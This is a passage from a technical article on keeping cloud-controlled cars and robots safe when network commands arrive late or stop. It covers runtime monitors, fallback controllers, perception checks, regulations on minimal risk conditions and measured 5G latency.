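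A sequence of commands from a server starts at a particular time, so the car must skip the commands whose time has passed and check the rest from its current position. If a plan to hold speed for one second and then brake arrives half a second late, the car may hold its speed for only the remaining half second and must then brake.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design with simulated robots that start on a circle and cross to the opposite side. They limited how much both planners could calculate so that the planners would make mistakes. With seven robots, the backup planner eventually proposed paths that crossed, and the monitor used the previous command sequence instead, which kept the robots safe. With twelve, the monitor used stored commands ten times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the required 1.7. In the seven-robot setting,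 a check that allowed for sensor errors or disturbances took at most about 2 milliseconds on a laptop.

Their second test used simulated F-16 aircraft, with a collision-avoidance system based on neural networks as the backup planner. The networks were designed for two aircraft, and when three flew towards the same point, two of them passed within 175 feet, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. With Black-Box Simplex and a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, the closest distance was 1,602 feet. Fifteen aircraft also crossed safely, in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

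Checking complicated plans can take too long. The aircraft simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so one processor would take 2.7 seconds to simulate a 10-second manoeuvre by fifteen aircraft, which is longer than the 2 seconds between the system's decisions. If a check runs out of time, the monitor abandons it and keeps the stored sequence, so the aircraft remain safe but follow the policy less often.

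A stored sequence can't respond to errors. If worn brakes deliver 5.4 m/s² instead of 6, the car needs 37.0 metres to stop from 20 m/s instead of 33.3. The monitor must allow for this when it accepts the sequence, and for everything other road users might do during the manoeuvre, which takes more than 4 seconds in the example. A fallback controller with onboard sensors can still react during that time.

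### What must hold when the backup ends

The last command has to be safe to repeat forever. For a car, this normally means standing still with the brakes on, somewhere the safety requirements allow. "Hold 20 m/s" can't be the last command, because every road eventually bends or has an obstacle on it.

Mehmood and colleagues needed other conditions for systems that keep moving. Their robots end each sequence with zero acceleration and continue in straight lines, so the monitor accepts a sequence only if those lines never cross. The aircraft must end nearly level, and the distance between every pair must have grown for several seconds. Before the first decision, each aircraft has a stored plan to fly in circles.

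A backup can also end while the car is still moving if an onboard controller then takes over. The backup's final state must lie in that controller's recoverable region, and the controller must be able to start without receiving a message.

### Robot policies that send sequences of actions

Many learned robot policies already send *action chunks*, each containing the next several actions and often covering about a second. The robot executes one chunk while the server computes the next. *SmolVLA* (2025) describes this arrangement with a client on the robot and a policy that can run on a remote server. In *Pixel* (2026), the robot keeps its action queue and body control onboard even when a server computes the policy. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) splits the model between a large part in the cloud, which responds in under 160 milliseconds, and a small decoder on the robot. The delay from observation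 to action is about 250 milliseconds, but the robot still receives 50 actions per second because each chunk contains several actions.

Chunks tolerate delay only up to a limit. In Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, the robot switches to a new chunk after s steps, and the new chunk arrives d steps after the request. If a chunk contains H actions, the method requires

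d ≤ s ≤ H − d.

The model fixes the actions that the robot will execute before the new chunk arrives, then fills in the rest so that the motion continues smoothly. The delay can be at most half the length of a chunk. A robot using this method could light a match despite delays of more than 300 milliseconds. Its chunks covered about a second, so the limit on the delay was roughly half a second.

Other systems have similar limits. The robot in *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (2026) requests a new chunk when 0.4 seconds of the old one remain. Network delay averaged 87 milliseconds, which leaves a comfortable margin under normal conditions but none during an outage. The analysis in *FASTER* (2026) treats the total delay, including network delay, as constant.

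An action chunk alone can't serve as a backup trajectory. A car braking at 6 m/s² needs 3.3 seconds to stop from 20 m/s, so it is still moving when a one-second chunk ends, and nobody has checked that this final state is recoverable. For a car, the monitor can simply add braking to a standstill to the end of each chunk and check the two together. The car can then follow the chunk for as long as it still has room to stop.

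### A local controller that the cloud improves

The third approach reverses the roles, so a local controller can always run the system and the cloud's commands are useful when they arrive but not required. Researchers in *model predictive control* (MPC) developed this approach before large robot policies existed. An MPC controller simulates the plant over a limited number of future steps, called the horizon, and searches for the best sequence of commands that satisfies all constraints. It applies the first command, measures the new state and repeats the calculation.

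In *An assisting Model Predictive Controller approach to Control over the Cloud*, Skarin, Eker and colleagues (2019) run the MPC in the cloud and a *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR) on the local device. The LQR only multiplies the deviation from the target by fixed numbers, so it needs very little computing power, but it ignores constraints. The states from which it respects them anyway form the *terminal set*. Every sequence from the cloud should end in this set. This is the same condition as for a backup that ends in motion, because the terminal set is the LQR's recoverable region.

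At each step, the local device requests plans with several different horizons from the cloud and uses the shortest feasible plan that returns in time. A short plan reaches the terminal set sooner, which helps if the connection fails.

When no reply arrives, the device could execute the rest of the last plan and then switch to the LQR. This would work with a perfect model and no disturbances. In one example, however, an error of about 2.7 percent in a single number of the model made the system stray visibly from the plan. Skarin and colleagues therefore mix the two controllers:

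command = β · (LQR command) + (1 − β) · (stored cloud command).

The weight β starts small and rises to 1 while the silence lasts. Any new reply ends the handover immediately.

One simulation used a ball on a tilting beam, with a decision every 50 milliseconds. When the target was close to the end of the beam, the local controller (an LQR) alone overshot and lost the ball. During a simulated outage of 1.8 seconds, the combined controller shifted gradually to the LQR and stayed there until the connection returned. The longest plan covered only 1.1 seconds, so the rest of the outage required the LQR.

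In another test, more than 76 percent of the simulated network delays exceeded the 50-millisecond limit. At least one usable plan still arrived in time for 75.6 percent of the decisions, partly because the system sent 17 requests for each one. Parallel requests would help a car less, because a crowded radio cell tends to delay them all.

The stability claim for this design assumes that the model is exact and the target doesn't change. Under those conditions, an MPC controller whose plans end in the terminal set remains stable and keeps finding feasible plans once it has found one. Stability means that a bounded input produces a bounded output, which doesn't imply safety, since the LQR is stable even when it rolls the ball off the beam. Skarin and colleagues also acknowledge that their gradual handover doesn't guarantee that the system stays within its constraints.

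Mixing commands can be dangerous even when each one is safe. If the stored plan passes an obstacle on the left and the local controller passes it on the right, their average may steer the car into it. Black and colleagues describe the same problem when a robot averages an old and a new action chunk. A car can still use a gradual handover for comfort, but the monitor has to check the mixed command like any other.

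*Cloud-Assisted Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Finite-Duration Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives a stronger guarantee for tasks with a definite end, such as a lane change. The system requests a complete plan from the cloud only once, at the start, and the cloud computes it with an accurate nonlinear model. A local MPC with a simpler linear model computes its own plan at every step. The system follows whichever plan has the lower worst-case cost, but it may follow the cloud's plan only while the measured state stays close enough to the predicted one. If the local MPC finds no feasible plan, the system continues with either the cloud's plan or the last feasible local one.

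Both planners leave a margin for prediction errors to guarantee that the constraints are met. In the first example, the state must finish within 2.5 units of the target. The cloud plans to finish within 2.04 units. The local controller's model is less accurate, so it plans to finish within 0.35. Li and colleagues prove that the real system meets its constraints if the cloud's first problem has a solution and disturbances stay within known limits.

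In a second example, a pendulum on a cart, neither planner succeeded alone. The local model was too inaccurate far from the upright position, and the cloud's plan accumulated errors because nothing corrected it along the way. Together they balanced the pendulum. In a self-driving car simulation, the combination also followed a path most accurately.

The proof assumes a known maximum delay, because the cloud has to predict where the system will be when the plan arrives. This assumption would be unnecessary if the car stayed in its lane until it received a plan, and discarded any plan whose start time had passed or whose predicted starting state was too far from the real one. Unbounded delay would then postpone the lane change, perhaps forever, but losing the connection during the manoeuvre would not affect safety.

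*VLA-ULAP* (Cao, Oi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division to learned models. It alternates between a large remote policy and a predictor with about 7.4 million parameters that runs on the robot in 21 milliseconds. In four simulated pairings of policy and benchmark, this removed 45 to 77 percent of the remote calls while keeping at least 95 percent of the original success rate. The calls follow a fixed schedule, so the robot would need an extra rule for unanswered calls.

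The split model in *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* never waits for a reply, because its onboard part uses the latest cloud result it has received. With one second of added delay, a real robot arm placed a toy in a box in 8 of 10 attempts, and in 7 of 10 when someone moved the target. A competing method failed every time. The researchers still consider a local fallback policy necessary for long disconnections, because even the general description of the task eventually goes out of date.

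Driving systems can use the cloud only for advice. In *Risk-Adaptive Edge–Cloud Visual Reasoning for Communication-Efficient Autonomous Driving*, the car waits up to 5 seconds for tactical advice while its onboard control continues. It ignores advice that the remote model scores below 0.60.

This approach preserves the most liveness, since the car can keep driving without the cloud, but it demands the most from the onboard controller. Dehler and colleagues state that the car can fall back on its local functions only if they can handle every driving scenario, which again means carrying a full driving system. Parsa and colleagues require only a fallback that can react to immediate dangers, and if the car has one, they allow a reply time of 300 milliseconds instead of 100. Ali, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems*, a review of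 cloud-based control, that how to certify such a fallback is still an open problem.

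## Whether the fallback controller is safe in real traffic

The switching theorem assumes that, from every recoverable state, the fallback controller keeps the car in admissible states using onboard resources alone. When engineers call such a controller verified, they mean that they have proved this for a model. The model specifies how the car moves, the minimum braking it is guaranteed to have, and what other road users may do. RSS, for example, assumes that the car in front won't brake harder than b_max. Most such proofs also assume reliable perception, including all the proofs for lane changes, motorway traffic and intersections that *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) reviewed.

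For a car with a cloud-hosted driving policy, that assumption must hold even when the connection fails and the car must detect obstacles using only its own sensors and software.

### What one driving proof covers

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) looked at four fatal crashes of cars under automated control. In three, the car did not detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, the software kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring their presence. The researchers therefore paired the learned driving software with a simple detector that only has to establish whether something is in the way, since a car can avoid an obstacle without knowing what it is. If the detector places an obstacle too close, the car only drives worse, but placing it too far away is dangerous, so that error needs a firm limit.

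The detector uses a lidar with a vertical stack of beams. On a flat road, each beam hits the ground further away than the one below it, so a line between neighbouring hits is nearly level. On an obstacle, each beam hits almost directly above the one below it, so the line is steep. The detector reports an obstacle where the line's angle jumps by more than 10 degrees. Engineers can use this geometry to calculate how tall an object must be for the detector to find it at a given distance.

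From this, Bansal and colleagues derive a speed limit below which the car can always stop in time:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

Here a is the braking rate, L is the longest computing delay, and D is the distance at which the detector is certain to find the lowest obstacle it must detect, minus a safety margin. The simulated car brakes at 7.5 m/s², has a computing delay of 10 milliseconds and must detect anything at least 0.75 metres high, such as the back of a saloon car. Its speed limit is 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. This implies a guaranteed detection distance of only about 21 metres, although the lidar reaches 100. Computing delay matters much less, since raising it from 10 to 50 milliseconds would lower the limit only to 17.4 m/s.

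The theorem states that a car below this speed never hits a stationary obstacle of the required height that the driving software has missed. It says nothing about a pedestrian who steps into the road or a car that turns across it. It also rests on several assumptions about the sensor and the scene:

- Every beam that meets a solid object within range returns a usable signal.
- The obstacle is wide enough to catch a beam, which for one real lidar means 17 centimetres at 75 metres.
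- At least one beam hits the road before the obstacle.
- Data inside the car arrive on time and complete.

Weather can break the first of these. By a rule of thumb in the paper, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth of normal, and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. In dense fog, the simulated car's lidar would have a range of 1 metre, but its lowest beam doesn't reach the road until 3.9 metres ahead, so the theorem no longer guarantees safety at any speed above zero.

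The detector did well within its limits. Bansal and colleagues ran it on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo, in which 7,565 labelled obstacles posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison confirmed 7,402 of them. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and counted no missed obstacles, attributing 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the detector had found but split into two parts. In simulation, they removed a vehicle in the car's path from the driving software's list of objects. When the car started below the speed limit, the results were the same as for a car that braked immediately. When it started above the limit, it collided more often than that car.

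A cloud policy would expose a gap in this design. Perception Simplex brakes only for obstacles that are missing from the driving software's list, and leaves the rest to that software. Suppose the server reports a parked van and then the connection fails. Perception Simplex doesn't brake because the van is on the list, but no new command arrives to steer the car around it. The car therefore has to discard the list when the list passes an age limit. Perception Simplex then treats every obstacle as missing and brakes for any that the car might hit.

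### Certified control

Jackson and colleagues doubt that a monitor with its own simplified perception can be good enough. They want a monitor to be *verifiable* (small enough to prove correct), *tolerant* (intervening only when necessary) and *sensitive* (preventing collisions across a wide range of ordinary conditions), and they argue that a conventional monitor can't be all three. In snow, for example, a monitor that ignores close lidar reflections until they fill a tenth of the view will miss a motorcycle that fills less. Lowering that threshold makes it brake for snowflakes. A program that distinguishes snow from motorcycles would solve this but make the monitor harder to verify.

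Their alternative uses the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The main controller submits a *certificate* with each proposed action, containing sensor readings that show the action is safe. The sensor signs each reading, so the controller can choose which readings to submit but cannot invent them. To justify driving on, the controller removes the points it classifies as snow and submits the rest. The monitor checks that every remaining point lies beyond the stopping distance, that the points span the whole lane, and that the gaps between them are small. Each point shows that a beam travelled that far without hitting anything, so if the points are dense enough, no obstacle larger than the gaps can be closer than the stopping distance.

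The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car. They dropped confetti in front of it to simulate snow, and the monitor still accepted certificates when the road was clear. Then they altered the controller to wrongly discard reflections from thin plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. This left holes in the certificate, and the monitor rejected it. The researchers also proved by hand that the monitor's code is correct. That code is 32 lines long, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries.

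The certificate shows only the size and shape of free space, so a paper bag leaves the same hole in it as a falling rock. A tall, very thin obstacle can also fit between the points. The tests were run on the assumption that the car always drove at its top speed, because it couldn't measure its speed accurately enough.

A server could assemble the certificates, but a signature doesn't prove that a reading is recent, so the monitor would have to allow for its age, as with any remote data. Jackson and colleagues mention a variant in which the certificate specifies where the monitor should look in its own readings. Those readings would be current, but the snowflakes would have moved by the time the certificate came back from the server. No certificate would arrive from the server during an outage, so the fallback controller needs a program in the car that builds them. In this example, that program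 is small enough to run there.

*Perception Simplex* describes the kind of monitor that Jackson and colleagues reject, but the two papers differ mainly in how far they tolerate false obstacles. Bansal and colleagues leave the filters that suppress false obstacles out of their mathematical model, and they tested for missed obstacles only in clear weather. A false obstacle is a serious problem while the cloud policy is driving, because the car may brake hard on an empty motorway, but it matters less once the fallback controller is already stopping the car. A simple detector is therefore easier to justify for the fallback controller than for a monitor that must check commands throughout the drive.

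### How much the car has to compute

Finding stationary obstacles ahead takes little computing power. Bansal and colleagues' detector processes a scan of 169,600 points in 40 milliseconds using one processor core of a small onboard computer, a tiny fraction of what a full driving model needs.

But braking in a straight line is enough only on a straight road. In a bend, the car has to stay in its lane while it slows down, so it must find the lane without the server. In an earlier version of *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues tested a certificate for lane lines on the model car and in simulation. To move to the hard shoulder, the car must also see to the side and rear and estimate how fast other vehicles are approaching. To reach the next exit, it must follow traffic, merge and read signs, which is most of what the cloud policy does. The computing power the car needs on board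 therefore depends on where it may stop.

### Places where stopping is dangerous

Suppose a truck is following the car, both at 20 m/s, when the car brakes because a command is missing. The truck driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the value that the European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles uses for other traffic at junctions. The truck then brakes at 5 m/s² and needs 70 metres to stop, including the distance it travels while the driver reacts.

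| Car brakes at | Car stops in | Gap the truck needs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | 36.7 m |
| 4 m/s² | 50.0 m | 20.0 m |
| 2 m/s² | 100.0 m | 3.8 m |

If the truck is 25 metres behind, it hits the car at 10.8 m/s when the car brakes hard, but stops in time when the car brakes at 4 m/s². Braking hard to avoid obstacles ahead therefore increases the risk of being hit from behind. A missing message alone doesn't justify that risk on a clear road, so the fallback controller should brake gently at first and harder only if an obstacle comes into range.

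Once the car has stopped in a motorway lane, every vehicle approaching from behind could hit it. A driver at 120 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 143 metres to stop. On a straight, open road, the driver can see the car from at least that far away. If the vehicle in front blocks the view and swerves at the last moment, the driver may see the stationary car from only 50 metres, and will cover that distance before touching the brakes.

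Stopping in a tunnel can prolong the connection loss that triggered the stop. If the car lost its connection because the tunnel has no signal, it will have no signal where it stops either, so the command it is waiting for cannot reach it there.

If the fallback controller can only brake and engineers declare it inadmissible to stand on the tracks, the monitor stops the car before every level crossing, even when the connection is perfect. Suppose the car is 5 metres long, the danger zone is 10 metres deep and the car is doing 20 m/s. If it starts braking at least 33.3 metres before the zone, it stops in front of it. If it starts less than 18.3 metres before the zone, it stops beyond it with its rear clear. If it starts anywhere in between, it stops on the tracks, so those 15 metres are unrecoverable. The car travels only about 2 metres per monitor period, so it can't pass through them between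 checks. At other speeds the unrecoverable stretch begins elsewhere but is just as long.

The car can cross only if its fallback controller has a second manoeuvre, in which it carries on until the car's rear is clear and then stops. Before committing to this, the car must confirm with its own sensors that the far side has room. At 20 m/s it must see 48 metres of free road. With the 21 metres that Bansal and colleagues' simulated detector can guarantee, it would have to slow to about 8.5 m/s. It must also assume that nobody else takes the space.

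A car that stops in shallow water on a flooded street may be safe for a minute but not for an hour. The detector offers little help because it detects objects that stick up from the road, and a flooded dip is below the road surface. Water may also reflect the beams away, which violates the assumption that they all return. The safest action could be to reverse or keep going, but the fallback controller can only brake.

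If a stationary car blocks an ambulance, the patient may die even if there is no collision. A definition of admissible states that covers only collisions omits this harm. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, notes that draft UN rules for automated driving call for automated vehicles to react appropriately to priority vehicles and avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic. To meet these rules while offline, the car would have to recognise an ambulance and pull aside without the server's help.

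Whether a stopped car is safe depends on where it stands and for how long. If engineers add a rule against stopping on a level crossing, but the fallback controller can still only brake, the car cannot be allowed to enter the crossing at all. The same applies to motorway lanes and tunnels if stopping there is also ruled out.

### The minimal risk condition

Standards and regulations call the intended end state a *minimal risk condition*. In its vocabulary entry *Minimal risk condition* (2023), the British standards body BSI defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip can't continue. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) says the engineering society SAE uses the term to mean basically where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. Neither description requires the stopped vehicle to be free of danger.

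The European Commission's regulation is more specific. The vehicle must slow to a standstill "in the safest possible place", taking traffic and infrastructure into account, and must warn its occupants and other road users. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², though it may brake harder after a severe failure. For the fallback controller to meet this aim at 20 m/s, the designer has to move the edge of the recoverable region from 33.3 to 50 metres.

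In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of them, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six months.

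The UN texts use the term *mitigated risk condition* and don't specify where the vehicle must stop. According to proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules set out when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how, or what the end state must be. Under the guidance, the vehicle should be fully stopped with the parking brake on. Examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. In a cloud-driven car, the fallback controller would need one processor core for the simplest of these, but would have to be nearly a complete driver for the most demanding.

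The drafters know about the gap. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a paper submitted in April, noted that manufacturers need not report a vehicle that reaches the condition in an unsafe location, and that the regulation doesn't define an unsafe location. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed requiring vehicles to aim for a safe place that complies with traffic rules when they leave the conditions they were designed for. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks the working papers, records that in July the drafters removed provisions on the chosen stopping place from a proposed guidance text. They postponed the question of what to do when that place may have contributed to a later collision. The group taking this up has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

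A manufacturer could therefore comply with the UN rules and still have a fallback controller that stops in a live lane. Compliance doesn't establish the theorem's premise, because the rules require a reduction in risk, while the premise is that every later state is admissible.

The easiest case is automated parking. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits it to 30 km/h, and a car braking at 6 m/s² from that speed stops in less than 6 metres. The surrounding traffic is usually slow too. If the parking system relies on information from outside the vehicle, the regulation requires that information to be available and secure throughout. Nobody can ensure that over a network with unbounded delay, but a car park operator could provide a dedicated local link, or the car could do without the information.

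### Waiting without a limit

Under the Commission's 2022 regulation, a vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition only after its self-checks or an operator has confirmed that the cause is gone. If the cause is a lost connection, the vehicle must wait as long as the outage lasts, and with unbounded delay that wait has no guaranteed limit.

The regulation does allow an operator to have a stranded vehicle move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h. A person in the car can request this during an outage, but a remote operator can't because the request would have to cross the failed network. The UN rules leave this open too. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), their text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, which switches the driving system off. In October, the United Kingdom suggested considering requirements for vehicles whose expected remote support doesn't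 arrive.

The longer a car stays stopped in traffic, the more likely it is to be hit. Suppose 1,000 vehicles an hour approach a car standing in a motorway lane, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting it. The probability of a collision is 1 percent after an hour and 21 percent after a day. If the chance per vehicle never falls below some fixed positive value and traffic keeps coming, the probability approaches 100 percent. A place that is acceptable for a two-minute stop may therefore be unacceptable for an indefinite one.

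Engineers can start from a set of *resting places* where the car could stay indefinitely, such as parking bays, lay-bys and driveways. The recoverable region then contains only the states from which the fallback controller can reach one of these places without entering an inadmissible state. The monitor accepts a cloud command only if the fallback controller could still reach a resting place in this way afterwards.

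This can work in two ways. The operator can keep the fallback controller simple and restrict the car to roads where a resting place is always close, such as a campus or a street with a continuous parking lane. Or the car can have a better controller. If motorway exits are 2 kilometres apart and the car continues at 10 m/s, it may have to drive for 200 seconds without the server. The server can supply the route to each exit in advance, but the car must respond to traffic by itself. Parsa and colleagues require the fallback to react to immediate dangers, which would be enough on the campus but not on the motorway.

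Even a good controller can't guarantee that the car will reach the exit, because other vehicles may block the way. Engineers therefore have to count being stopped in a queue as an admissible state, and the controller has to move the car forward when the queue moves.

### The responsibility of following drivers

Engineers can answer some of these cases without a better controller. Drivers have a duty to keep enough distance to stop, so a car that brakes predictably and gets hit from behind has not caused the collision. RSS bases its guarantee on this idea. For the truck, engineers can add an assumption to the model that following drivers can cope with braking at up to 4 m/s². If a truck driver follows too closely to cope with that braking, the collision falls outside the guarantee, and few people would blame the car.

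The reply is weaker for a car that has been standing in a motorway lane for an hour. A driver with a clear view who hits it while looking at a phone is responsible, but a designer who knows how often drivers look at phones can predict that such crashes will happen. The Commission's 2022 regulation defines unreasonable risk as an increase in the overall risk to occupants and other road users, compared with a manually driven vehicle in similar service, so a crash counts regardless of who is at fault.

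Stopping can cause harm even when no other road user is at fault. If the car stops on a level crossing, a train driver who has done nothing wrong can't stop in time. If it stops in rising water, the danger doesn't come from another driver, and if it blocks an ambulance, the ambulance is late even when everyone behind the car has behaved perfectly. Other drivers' responsibility to avoid a stopped car also doesn't excuse a poor choice of stopping place. If the car could have reached the shoulder with its onboard equipment but stopped in the lane instead, the duty of care falls on the people who designed it to do so.

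## How often the fallback drives: ordinary delay, outages and attacks

The switching theorem holds whether the fallback controller brakes at every corner or never has to act, but for passengers and operators that difference decides whether a cloud policy is worth having. The policy's share of the driving depends on the model's speed, the network along the route and the rule for returning control after an interruption.

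### What the New York study calculated

Parsa and colleagues worked out which combinations of model, network and fleet size could return driving decisions in time in New York City. They set a *reactive* budget of 100 milliseconds for cloud commands that steer the car in the current planning cycle, because the car plans ten times a second. They set a *deliberative* budget of 300 milliseconds for cases where the cloud only refines a plan, and this budget requires an onboard fallback.

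The comparison covers three classes of model. The server times below assume 2025 hardware and a car that does the first stage of image processing itself.

| Model | Operations per pass | Server time | Yearly cost of running it in the car instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact end-to-end network | 1.7 trillion | 1 ms | $400 |
| Vision-language model | 24.7 trillion | 58 ms | $1,000 |
| Vision-language-action model | 60 trillion | 145 ms | $8,500 |

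The largest model misses the reactive budget even over a perfect network. Sensing, computing and actuation alone take 132 to 164 milliseconds, depending on how the car and server divide the work. About 114 milliseconds of that goes to reading the model's weights from memory, because the model produces its output piece by piece and the processor has to read the weights again for each piece. Parsa and colleagues project that faster memory will bring the total below 100 milliseconds in 2027. They also note that storing the weights at lower precision would halve the reading time, and that a model producing the whole trajectory at once would avoid most of it. Since the delay comes largely from how this model is designed, it may fall within the budget before 2027.

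Uplink capacity separately limits how many cars can use a cloud policy. A car that uploads raw sensor data needs 100 megabits per second, one that uploads compact features needs 25, and one that does most of the processing itself needs 3. If a tenth of the city's 2.2 million vehicles used a cloud policy and 45 percent of those were on the road, each radio cell would serve about ten of them on average. Current 5G could carry only about 2 percent of the city's vehicles if they sent raw data, and about 9 percent if they sent features. 5G-Advanced, the next version of the standard, raises the figure for features to between 10 and 30 percent.

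The study examined 1,296 combinations. For 2026, 487 of them meet the reactive budget and 903 meet the deliberative one. Of the 432 combinations with the largest model, none meets the reactive budget and 293 meet the deliberative one. The study therefore concludes that the cloud can drive only under certain conditions. With the largest model, the car needs an onboard controller to handle immediate dangers, but a car built on the switching theorem has to carry a fallback controller anyway.

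They recommend that certification require an onboard fallback, which could be a compact end-to-end model running entirely in the car or, at a minimum, the split that uploads the least data. The split would help on a poor connection but not during an outage, because its last stage still runs on the server. The compact model may add little cost, because it needs 85 trillion operations per second and a car that uploads features to the largest model already carries hardware for 550 trillion. That hardware would otherwise be idle during an outage. Parsa and colleagues acknowledge that their cost comparison leaves out the fallback's hardware.

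A combination passes their test if the chance of exceeding the budget is at most one in 100,000 per decision. At ten decisions a second, that means one late reply every 2.8 hours on average, which would hardly ever bring in the fallback controller. But this result depends on how they model long delays. They treat the radio, routing and downlink delays as independent, each with a fixed minimum plus an exponentially distributed extra. For routing over 5G the minimum is 1 millisecond and the mean is 5, so the probability of a routing delay above 100 milliseconds is

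e^(−99/4) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹,

and the probability of one above a second is less than 10⁻¹⁰⁸. Only the wait for the uplink in a crowded cell can grow long in this model. Tunnels, failed handovers and broken servers don't occur in it.

### What cars have measured

In *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) studied the same uplink on real roads. They drove loops of 4 to 6 kilometres in Minneapolis about 70 times while sending camera and lidar data to a server in the same region. They wanted to know whether a person could drive the car remotely, but a cloud policy needs much the same data.

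With the raw stream from one front camera, the median delay from the car to the server was 73.5 milliseconds. The delay was between 100 and 500 milliseconds for 16.2 percent of frames and more than 500 milliseconds for another 8.7 percent. With the better of two video compression methods, only 0.487 percent of frames took more than 100 milliseconds, including the time to encode and decode them. That is still almost 500 times the rate that Parsa and colleagues allow, and the measured delay leaves out the model's computing time and the trip back to the car. For lidar, the median delay was about 6 seconds for full scans and 2 seconds for heavily thinned ones.

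The three operators' average uplink speeds were 47, 72 and 78 megabits per second, all too slow for a car uploading raw data, which needs 100 megabits per second in the New York study. Commands to the car are small and travelled much faster, with a median delay of 17 milliseconds. The bottleneck is therefore the car's report to the server, so a command can arrive promptly but be based on an old scene.

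During one drive with three cameras, the delay per frame rose from 0.1 to 4 seconds, and the disruption lasted more than 30 seconds. The uplink speed had dropped sharply, and the car had gone through several *handovers*, in which its connection passes from one base station to another. On average, a handover nearly doubled the delay while it was happening. At corners, the connection sometimes switched to another cell and back within 15 seconds.

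In such an episode, frames arrive late because they wait in a queue. A cloud-driven car would keep receiving commands at the usual rate, but each could be based on a scene up to 4 seconds old. At 20 m/s, the car travels 80 metres in that time. Counting arrivals would not reveal the problem, but a monitor that measures the age of the scene would reject the commands. The car can shorten the episode by discarding queued frames and sending only the newest. Fezeu and colleagues found that dropping frames and using several operators reduce the longest delays but do not solve the underlying problem.

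Other road tests report typical delays of under a second. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues, 2025) measured an average round trip of 47 milliseconds, and 202 milliseconds from an event in front of the camera to its appearance on the remote driver's screen. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) found the same median of 202 milliseconds from camera to screen for a parked car on a 4G network, plus 318 milliseconds from the remote steering wheel to the car's steering. A 5G network that shared the 4G core was only 10 to 20 milliseconds faster. Cameras, video encoding, screens and steering motors account for much of these totals. A cloud policy needs no screen, so it could respond sooner than a remote human, but averages from good connections don't show how long the delay gets in the worst minute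 of a journey.

A second connection can cover gaps in the first. Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, drove through Modena at about 30 km/h and sent every video packet over both 5G and a network of roadside radio stations. The roadside network lost few packets near its stations but failed outside their range. 5G usually continued there, although it also had gaps.

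Satellite connections fail for other reasons. In the urban tests of *Towards Reliable Connectivity* (2025), two satellite connections had delays below 100 milliseconds until the vehicle turned at an intersection. One then disappeared for more than 20 seconds, while the other cut out at intervals of about a second. If two connections each failed for 30 seconds an hour at unrelated times, both would be down together for an average of only a quarter of a second per hour, but a second connection doesn't help in a tunnel, where both fail at once.

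### Why the grouping of late replies matters

Say that 1 percent of replies miss their 0.1-second cycle and that the car can hold its last command for 1.2 seconds. That is about the expiry time for a car at 20 m/s with a clear gap of 60 metres. The fallback controller takes over after twelve misses in a row. If each miss were independent of the others, the probability of twelve in a row from any given cycle would be

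0.01¹² = 10⁻²⁴.

At ten cycles a second, the car would wait about 3 million billion years for its first fallback.

Now let the misses come in outages instead. The car has six an hour, and their lengths are exponentially distributed with an average of 5 seconds. The connection is down for 30 seconds an hour, or 0.83 percent of the time, slightly less than before. But an outage outlasts the expiry time with probability e^(−1.2/5) = 0.79, so the fallback controller takes over

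6 × 0.79 ≈ 4.7

times an hour. The two cars have nearly the same percentage of late replies. The first never falls back, and the second does so about every 13 minutes.

The grouping also determines what a longer expiry time can achieve:

| Expiry time | Fallbacks per hour |
|---|---|
| 0.23 s (holding 20 m/s, gap of 40 m) | 5.7 |
| 1.2 s (gap of 60 m) | 4.7 |
| 4.23 s (gap of 120 m) | 2.6 |
| 10 s | 0.8 |
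| 25 s | 0.04 |

To reduce fallbacks to one in 25 hours of driving, the car would have to drive without the server for 25 seconds, covering half a kilometre at 20 m/s. It can't do that in traffic by holding a command, so it would need a local controller that can follow the road and respond to other vehicles.

Slowing down where coverage is poor is a cheaper remedy. At 10 m/s the car needs only 8.3 metres to stop, so with the same 60-metre gap its expiry time rises from 1.2 to about 5 seconds. Fallbacks drop from 4.7 to 2.2 an hour.

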